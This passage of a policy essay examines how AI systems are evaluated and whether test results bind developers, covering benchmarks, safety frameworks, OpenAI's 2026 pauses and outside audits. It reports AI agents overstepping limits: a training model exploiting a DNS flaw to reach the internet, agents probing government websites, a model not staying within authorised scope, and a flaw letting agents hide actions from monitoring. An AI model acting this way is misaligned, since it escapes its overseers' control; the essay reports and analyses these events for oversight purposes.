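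Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers use software to pick out the worrying ones. This works badly for rare harms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of a million conversations contain dangerous medical advice. A detector that catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read about 110 private conversations to find each dangerous one, and they would never see the ten that the detector missed.

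The records also end when the conversation ends. A developer can see that a chatbot told someone with chest pain to rest, but not whether that person went to hospital anyway.

### Letting affected people define the harm

Someone has to define dangerous advice before anyone can test for it. Wallach and colleagues want people with different perspectives to help decide on the definition, because debating it doesn't require technical training. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) likewise refers to harms as perceived by the people and communities who might suffer them. Evaluators could ask patients, carers or benefit claimants which mistakes would hurt them most, then base the scoring rules on their answers.

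In the ranking exercise in *Safe for Whom?*, professionals largely agreed on which facts matter for advice about debt, with an agreement score of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. For advice about drinking, gambling and similar habits, the score was 0.15. Evaluators therefore have good reason to ask people who have lived with an addiction as well, and this is probably the area where asking them would be most useful. Their answers would also be a better basis for client profiles than a professional's guess.

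Car safety is a precedent for widening a definition. In Europe, the definition of "crashworthiness" grew to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists, who had no part in buying the car. But participation takes time and money, and a dozen volunteers can't represent everyone with their condition. The case for wider participation also rests on argument so far, and Wallach and colleagues don't test whether it produces scores that predict harm better.

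### Incident reports

Pharmaceutical regulators keep databases to which doctors, patients and manufacturers report side effects. *Toward an evaluation science* describes how reports to the US vaccine database, VAERS, helped uncover cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. A US database for medical devices revealed failures related to patients' race, and these informed new guidelines on who should take part in trials. In both cases, reports from ordinary use exposed a risk to one group that earlier testing had not addressed.

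Incident reporting costs little per user and can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, but it is a poor way to measure how common they are. Forty reports could mean 40 injuries if everyone reports, or 4,000 if only one person in a hundred does. Publicity also changes the number of reports, so a rise doesn't always mean a product has become more dangerous.

Harms from AI systems are often harder to trace to their cause than harms from drugs. A patient with an unexpected heart problem usually sees a doctor, who may suspect the vaccine. Someone who loses money after following a chatbot's advice may blame the market and never report the chatbot. Reports will therefore be most useful for sudden harms with an obvious link to the system. If a public body held the reports, outsiders would have some evidence that did not come from the developer's records.

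### How a benchmark misleads its user

Even with these methods available, a company that needs a chatbot will probably look at benchmark scores first, because they are free and exist on the day of release. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced BenchRisk, which scores how far such users can rely on a benchmark. They analysed 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 precautions against them.

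Each way a benchmark can mislead starts with a severity *s* between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, the worst case. If precautions cut the severity by a share *a* and the likelihood by a share *b*, the benchmark earns *s* − *s*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) points. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune a model to it, a problem with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, limits how often developers can run it. McGregor and colleagues judged that this reduces the likelihood by 70%, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has no such limit and earns no points for this problem.

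BenchRisk adds up the points under five headings and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100:

- Comprehensiveness is how much of its stated subject the benchmark covers. Sixteen benchmarks had no precaution against defining a task too broadly to cover it.
- Intelligibility is whether users can understand the results. Only AILuminate's makers had studied what potential users need from the way it presents them.
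- Consistency is whether the scores vary too much by chance, and benchmarks did fairly well on it.
- Correctness is whether bias distorts the scores, for instance because a language model wrote the questions and they happen to suit that model.
- Longevity is whether the scores stay meaningful over time. AILuminate scored 75 and a private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52, but none of the others scored above 28.

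Longevity scores are low mainly because academics publish their questions so that others can repeat the work. A secret test lasts longer but leaves users dependent on whoever runs it, so a low score isn't always a fault.

The scores involve a lot of judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored BBQ, the bias test, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. The severities are experts' estimates. At least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate, which had the best average score. McGregor and colleagues want benchmark makers to score their own work in future, without having to give evidence for their answers, which would make it easy for makers to score themselves too generously.

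BenchRisk also has trouble detecting a test that measures the wrong thing. It gave BBQ 66 for correctness, one of the higher scores, although Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. A buyer can use BenchRisk to rule out a fragile benchmark, but still has to check whether the benchmark is relevant to the intended use.

### What an evaluation science would involve

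*Toward an evaluation science* argues that the field should combine these methods. Its ten authors include people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic as well as universities. They say a science of evaluation needs testable theories, measurements that are consistent and hold outside the test, and regular improvements to its instruments. They think evaluators should study how systems behave in particular settings and give up on vague targets such as "general intelligence".

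The central idea is a feedback loop in which problems found through monitoring lead to new pre-release tests. For example, if monitoring showed that code written by an AI system runs correctly but that programmers often misunderstand it and use it in the wrong place, evaluators would add a readability test.

The paper also calls for permanent, funded institutions. Running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even though two companies waived theirs, and took 20,000 hours on A100 chips for the open ones. Researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours. Trials with people cost even more than HELM and need ongoing funding.

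The paper's historical examples depended on law as well as science. The US Food and Drug Administration got its wide powers from a 1938 act, and a 1966 act led to the American road safety agency. That agency set standards, monitored cars on the road and had millions of defective vehicles and tires recalled. Better measurement of AI systems would help a regulator do similar work, but it can't replace the legal power to order a recall.

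### Testing a health-advice assistant

Suppose a health service wants to offer an assistant that tells the public whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The figures in this example are invented.

A benchmark can test whether the assistant gives the right advice when given a full description of the problem. The service collects 500 cases, doctors agree on the right advice for each, and the assistant gets 95% right, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The service then adds a profile to each case, with details such as pregnancy or use of blood thinners, and has doctors mark the same answers again. Accuracy falls to 80%. The developer responds by making the assistant ask about pregnancy and medicines before it gives advice. This takes a few weeks, and the service owns the data.

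A user study can show whether people decide better with the assistant than without it. Half of 2,200 volunteers use the assistant and half use whatever they normally would. The assistant's users make the right decision 50% of the time, compared with 44% for the others, a much smaller gain than the service might have expected from the benchmark score. Of the assistant's users, 4% stay at home when they need an ambulance, compared with 3% of the others. The trial is too small to tell whether that difference is real, but if it is, it could lead to deaths. The service therefore starts in one region and watches it closely.

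Monitoring can show what goes wrong in actual use. In the first month, users have 200,000 conversations with the assistant. Doctors review a random 2,000, with names removed, and find dangerous advice in ten. This suggests about 1,000 such conversations that month, though the true figure could plausibly be from about 500 to 1,800. Six of the ten involve parents asking how much medicine to give a small child, a use that neither the benchmark nor the trial covered. The service blocks such questions and adds them to the benchmark. Since its records don't show what the parents did next, it also asks emergency departments to report any case where a patient mentions the assistant.

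The service needed the benchmark, because it would have been wrong to give the assistant to volunteers without first checking that it knew some medicine. But the service could not have learned how people describe their symptoms, or found out about the parents, by improving the benchmark.

### Noise, delay and access to data

Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variance to the result. She also said that people don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. This could be a reason to improve the narrow tests first.

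Good design can reduce the noise. Suppose that *m* people each have *k* conversations with a system, that *B* is the variance between people and that *W* is the variance between one person's conversations. The variance of the average score is then *B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*). If *B* and *W* are both 1, 50 people with 20 conversations each give a variance of 0.021, while 1,000 people with one conversation each give 0.002. Both designs use 1,000 conversations, but the second has about a tenth of the variance. Evaluators should therefore spend their money on recruiting more people, especially since they also want to learn how people differ. A benchmark avoids this noise only by leaving people out, including the user with anorexia.

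Delay is harder to deal with. The models in Bean and colleagues' trial were already old when the results came out. Health services could keep a standing panel of volunteers and a fixed set of cases, so that they can run a small trial of each new version within weeks. Developers can go faster by randomly giving some users the new version and some the old, but they have to measure more than whether users like it. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on real users before launch, and those users liked it. Benchmarks also age quickly, as the longevity scores show.

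Privacy limits what anyone can learn from real conversations, especially about health. People can donate their conversations, as they did for the WildChat collection, but donors may differ from everyone else, and someone who is ashamed of an addiction is unlikely to volunteer. Removing names doesn't always help, because a few details about an illness, a job and a town can identify a person. A trial avoids most of these problems by asking for consent beforehand, but its participants know that researchers are watching.

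Developers' control over usage data is the most serious of these obstacles. A company can decide what its staff study in the records and which findings it publishes, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Kempermann and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the EU's Digital Services Act might loosen this control. The Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess serious effects on users' physical and mental well-being, and to give approved researchers access to data. ChatGPT had 41.3 million users in the EU by March 2025, and Kempermann and colleagues thought the EU was increasingly likely to apply these rules to it. If it did, outsiders could study how chatbots respond to vulnerable people in real conversations instead of invented ones.

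### Which harms can be tested this way

These methods work best for harms that happen soon, to people whom researchers can identify, and often enough to count. Examples include wrong medical advice, unsuitable financial advice and misplaced trust in a false answer. The methods can also detect when a system works well for most people but badly for those with a disability, if evaluators recruit enough disabled participants to measure the difference.

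Rare disasters can't be studied in the setting of use, because no trial or sample of conversations is large enough to contain one. For a cyberattack or a new pathogen, tests of what a model can do remain better evidence before release.

Slow social change is the other large gap. People may gradually lose skills that they hand over to AI, come to depend on chatbots for companionship, or stop trusting doctors and newspapers. A trial lasting a few weeks can't detect these changes. *Toward an evaluation science* calls for longer studies of how people's relationships with AI systems develop, and notes that researchers have published few. Even a long study may fail if nearly everyone uses AI, because there is no comparable group of non-users. People who avoid chatbots are also affected by them, for instance when their newspaper or their child's teacher uses one.

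Researchers can sometimes get around this when a system reaches different places at different times. If one school district adopts an AI tutor a year before its neighbour, researchers can compare how pupils' skills change in the two districts during that year. They would need to measure those skills before either district starts using the tutor, because they can't collect that baseline later.

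## Do test results bind the developer's decisions?

The company that builds a frontier model usually decides how to respond to test results, under rules it wrote itself. By contrast, a school district that tries out an AI tutor and dislikes the results can refuse to buy it. Whether testing a frontier model protects anyone depends on how far the company's rules require it to act, and on whether it follows them when doing so is expensive.

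### The burden of proof

Some campaigners who want a ban on superintelligent AI argue that outside testing assumes regulations that don't exist. Apollo Research has published the assumptions behind its work, and the first two are that regulations require independent audits and require action after a worrying result. Without such regulations, the campaigners say, nobody has to respond when evaluators find a danger. As far as they know, no outside evaluation has forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. They also say testing draws money and attention away from efforts to pass such regulations.

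The campaigners also object that testing for dangerous capabilities puts the burden of proof on the wrong party, because a company can carry on until somebody demonstrates a danger. Leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it. In these circumstances, the campaigners think a company should have to show that its research will not kill everyone before continuing it. AISI says that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

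The two rules lead to different decisions when the evidence is unclear. To use invented figures, suppose experts put the chance that a new model has a catastrophic capability at 10%, and the available tests would detect it 80% of the time and never give a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is still about 2%, since 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022. A company that may continue until someone proves a danger would release the model. A company required to show that the chance is below 1% would have to hold the model back and find better tests or build safeguards.

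Defenders of testing reply that the burden of proof falls on the public by default, because companies may do whatever the law allows until someone persuades legislators to change it. For example, American manufacturers could once sell almost any drug. Congress waited until 1962 to make them prove that a drug worked, and it acted after a public outcry over a disaster, with a regulator already in place. Legislators also find it easier to require a test that already exists. If evaluators have worked out the methods and trained the staff, a law only has to make companies cooperate with them.

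This account of how rules come about is persuasive. It is hard to establish whether testing has diverted effort from lawmaking, since nobody knows what the same people would otherwise have done. But the claim that no regulation exists is too strong. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Under a law of this kind, the limits on a company are only as strict as its own promises.

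### What the frameworks promise

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper from SaferAI, scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and a firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

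| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, which comes to 54% overall. A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying promises that others have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt risk officers, board committees and internal audits like those in banking or aviation. Better analysis may require methods that nobody has developed yet.

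Several of the frameworks' weakest points concern tying decisions to test results. No framework states what probability of disaster the company would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm would be acceptable. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, 50%, for a commitment to stop work if safeguards fall short. In xAI's version, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Almost no company promised to look for kinds of risk that it had not already listed.

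The frameworks do better on procedure. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, which top management accepts or rejects. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Management can also decide without the group. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Readers can often learn who will decide, but seldom which test result would require the company to stop.

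These scores rate written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI's researchers call their criteria aspirational and accept that scoring involves judgement. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. AI Lab Watch's rating, which counted evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% from SaferAI.

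Companies can also rewrite a framework as their models improve. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber evaluations when it was released in July 2025. The final version, published in August, left them out. This broke no final commitment, and the timing does not prove a motive, but a company is not bound by a threshold it can remove after a model exceeds it. Google DeepMind made smaller changes of the same kind between two versions of its framework. It had promised to update its safety cases after red-teaming, but now says it "may" do so if it deems this necessary. One of its thresholds had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example, but was replaced with a vaguer reference to "historical rates".

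### When a competitor is less careful

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share evidence that they are stronger.

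OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards can do less good once a similar model is available without them. Suppose 90 of 100 criminals who want help with an attack can get it from the competitor. OpenAI's safeguards stop only the other ten, while still turning away honest customers whose requests resemble the criminals'. This reasoning holds only if the two models are about equally capable. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so a criminal who already had Sol could still gain a lot from Astra.

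Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. One worry, which SaferAI's researchers also mention, is that companies could lower their standards in response to one another. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor keeps its standards from falling below those of the least careful company, but that company may use a relative standard too. Google DeepMind's framework allows it to justify a release on the ground that the model adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models, and Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

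OpenAI also takes competitors into account in ordinary release decisions. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. That passage does not require OpenAI to disclose that the comparison influenced the outcome. When OpenAI explained why it could release Astra, it cited its own safeguards and did not mention the competitor clause.

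Anthropic had a similar clause in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. It argued that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and said it might then lower its own requirements. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the promise to pause even if others did not. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition is much looser than OpenAI's, which applies only after a competitor has released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. A company can lack a lead merely because its competitors are making good progress, so in a close race the old promise would rarely apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, while xAI and Google DeepMind made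 their changes without clear justification.

OpenAI has since issued a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the EU's AI Act. The company intends to keep using and revising the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### What stopped in 2026

Weak written commitments do not show that a company will never stop. OpenAI halted or delayed work several times between July and November 2026, partly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards:

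| What stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | Until each kind of work met new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Mainly the break-in | Two weeks |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Tests that could not rule out the Critical level | From 7 August, until each activity complied |
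| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The break-in and Astra's test results | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model in training got onto the internet on 20 September | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Past its planned October date |

The September incident began when a model found a flaw in the network's settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and used it to gain limited internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 takes the figure of 11 days from OpenAI's own account in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

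GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case in the table in which OpenAI withheld a planned release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month, so the delay for customers was probably only weeks.

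Anthropic also stopped some work. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had disclosed the breaches by its models a month earlier.

When OpenAI announced the pauses in August, it did not say who ordered them. Under its framework, top management makes these decisions, the Safety Advisory Group advises, and the board's committee provides oversight. In November OpenAI wrote that the advisory group "may" review the company's judgements about whether protections are sufficient, so it is unclear which judgements the group did review.

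As far as is known, the precautions mainly took time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't quantify them. It estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits on Astra would also block some customers' legitimate defensive work. The company expected its checks to interrupt some tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

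One of the new rules puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the campaigners want, but only for single runs. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts safety, security and research staff. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家. OpenAI has not gone as far for whole training programmes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that on 29 September the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it was building towards.

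### Thresholds or incidents?

The pause of 7 August is the best evidence that a threshold set in advance can affect a decision. OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before Astra existed. Its staff concluded one night that they could not rule it out for Astra, and the next day the company announced that it was pausing the Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI did not need proof that Astra was dangerous, and no member of the public had used it.

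However, OpenAI's response was narrower than its framework seemed to require. The 2025 version says that if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. One critic had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and did not consider the document "much of a commitment". When Astra came close to the Critical level, OpenAI stopped some work and let the rest continue under new controls. On 18 August it was still saying that it would revise the framework.

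OpenAI could answer that it had specified the necessary controls by 7 August and paused everything that fell short of them, so the halt had served its purpose. A stricter reader could say that a company is not bound by a standard it writes on the day it needs one. The wording allows either reading, and SaferAI's researchers penalised this kind of vagueness.

The incidents had wider effects, although the framework required less in response. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework commits it only to checking that evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running code or using internet tools across its research clusters, then halted part of its training for two weeks. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether.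 Anthropic's pauses also followed breaches.

OpenAI disputes that the break-in alone explains its August measures. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company also cited Astra's results and described the measures as part of a wider tightening of standards for more capable models. The break-in and the results came within weeks of each other, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the results alone would have delayed the largest training run.

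The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither explanation neatly. If the reports are right, OpenAI stopped the model because of a test result, without any new victim outside the company. But the test concerned whether the model stayed within its instructions, and the 2025 framework sets its High and Critical thresholds only for capabilities. OpenAI seems to have used its own judgement about a bad result, after a summer in which its agents had repeatedly gone where they were not allowed. The 2026 record suggests that incidents led to the broadest stops and that thresholds also mattered, mainly in determining which work needed stronger protection. This record covers one company over a few months, so it is weak evidence of what others would do.

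### A record of results and decisions

Testing the model alone cannot show whether the results bind the developer's decisions, because developers can make opposite decisions after seeing the same score. Suppose two companies have models that reach the same threshold. One delays its release because its policy requires it, and the other delays because a customer has just been hacked. Next time, if nothing has gone wrong in public, only the first company is likely to delay. To distinguish them, an evaluator would have to study the people who received the results and what else was influencing them.

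The most informative cases have only one possible reason for a pause, such as a model crossing a threshold in a quiet month when a release would be profitable. Cases in which the company didn't pause matter just as much. Companies announce their pauses, but they have less reason to announce that they considered pausing and decided against it. Ten announced pauses would be much more impressive if there had been 11 occasions to pause than if there had been 200.

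The Michael Dukakis Institute has proposed a registry of systems that cross important capability thresholds. It would list the evaluations behind each classification, the tools and environments the system can use, and the safeguards it needs. The institute credits OpenAI with disclosing unusually much about Astra, but notes that the company rated its own model on its own scale. A registry like this would help people compare companies. To show whether results bind decisions, it would also need to contain:

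- The framework in force on the day of the test, with earlier versions, so that nobody can quietly move a threshold after a model has passed it.
- Each result that reached or approached a threshold, and the date on which each decision-maker learned of it.
- What the safety staff recommended, who made the decision, and whether that person overruled them.
- What stopped and what continued, with start and end dates, including the occasions on which nothing stopped.
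- The reasons written down at the time, including any incident, competitor or launch date that influenced the decision.

Much of this should already exist inside OpenAI. In its framework, the company promises to document the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, and OpenAI is supposed to publish its reasons for major releases, though it may redact them. In September the company recommended keeping transcripts of its agents' work in storage that nobody can alter. It could store its managers' decisions in the same way.

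Companies have a reason to resist keeping written records, which can become evidence against them. If California fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, a note that management overruled its safety staff could make a violation easier to prove. Some companies might respond by writing less down or promising less. A legislature could reduce this temptation by setting a minimum for what developers must promise in their frameworks and by punishing them more heavily for a missing record than for an honest one that shows a violation.

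## Can outside assessors be independent enough?

A company's record of its test results and decisions will convince the public only if someone outside the company can check that nothing is missing. Outside testers have rarely been able to do this. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, and for GPT-5 these covered subjects such as deception and hacking. But testers can't learn from a model's responses to prompts whether staff ignore alarms from the monitoring software, who can switch off a safeguard or what managers knew when they approved a release.

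Several groups have proposed that outsiders assess the company as well as the model. Assessors would need access to the company's systems, staff and documents, which so far only the company can grant. This makes it harder for them to be independent, because the company can deny further access to an assessor who criticises it.

### Auditing a company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something like financial audits for AI companies. In a financial audit, accountants read confidential books and publish a conclusion that investors can rely on. An AI auditor would use deep access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims. The auditor would also judge the company's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues think publishing more documents cannot replace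 audits, because companies have good reason to keep some details secret and interpreting those details takes expertise.

The audit would cover the whole company because a good result for one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, a model might refuse every request for help with hacking while the company keeps the model's weights on a server that a competent thief could break into. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects. Brundage and colleagues' examples of social effects are addiction to AI and self-harm. Power concentration is not among them, but an auditor who reads governance records would at least see who makes the decisions.

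Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 is the best that outside assessors were doing in January 2026. They can say something about a particular system but rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
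- At AAL-3, auditors would take still less for granted. Nobody yet has the techniques or the organisation to do this.
- At AAL-4, which is also not yet feasible, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Even at the level recommended for the leading companies, an auditor could not rule out a serious deception. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, because a new model or software change can make it out of date within days.

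The paper has dozens of authors, including people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have since become assessors at OpenAI. These contributors know assessment work well, and their organisations would benefit if companies had to commission more of it.

### Seven questions about working inside

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors could get the necessary access through embedded assessments, in which they work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access like an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. An assessor on site can follow up an unexpected finding in person with the engineer responsible, and the company can show the assessor secret material without sending it off site.

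The paper concentrates on the risks of AI that developers use internally. It sets out seven questions that the company and the assessors have to settle:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of the company's AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, the alignment of its models | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
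| How long do they stay? | A fixed time, a flexible time or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events or unannounced | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Which terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
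| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a government body | The senior employee, then the board, and later also the government |

If the developer refuses a request for information, it should explain why. It could redact sensitive details from a report, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. The assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would then say publicly which recommendations it intends to follow.

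Companies have reason to be wary of outside assessors, who may come across trade secrets by accident and whose reports could lead to lawsuits. The worry about lawsuits is realistic, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and what the state's attorney general counted as dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising assessors, limiting what they take off the premises and making them wait before they work for a competitor. Some of these precautions could weaken the assessment, since an engineer may be less frank about a safety problem with a company escort in the room.

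### Researchers without an invitation

Another way to get independent results is to protect outside researchers whom the company did not choose. In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test public AI products in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts, even if their tests broke the terms of service, as long as they followed rules for reporting what they found. These researchers need no contract with the company and have no reason to please it, but they have only the access that any customer has.

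The proposal has not become a settled rule, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still asking policymakers and developers to introduce targeted safe harbours. These protections would cover only auditors and researchers who follow established best practices, and would not remove anyone's liability for real harm.

### What METR was able to see

METR has done much of the early outside assessment inside AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. METR designed the exercise to assess companies at regular intervals,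 whether or not they were about to release a model.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer.

After the Hugging Face break-in, staff from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave, worked at OpenAI for six days to find out what the agents had done. They could not send prompts to the model involved or look directly at data from the affected infrastructure. They also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters investigation, OpenAI changed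 the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

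OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended. The two groups had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what it had redacted. These visits are good evidence that a few outsiders with access can find real flaws quickly, but weaker evidence of independence, because the companies had so much control over what the public learned.

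### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows that an outside assessor can be useful even without finding a hidden danger. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR examined that part of the report and non-public material, and published its review in May.

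METR found several weaknesses. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough and their framing could have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. Its argument also did not address the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it, which could be dangerous too.

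The size of the sample probably mattered more than the miscounted answer. Suppose that, in a hypothetical survey, 20 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not replace them. With 95% confidence, up to about 14% of all staff might still disagree. With only 19 answers, the limit would be about 15%. The mistake is still worth reporting because it suggests that nobody had checked the summary carefully.

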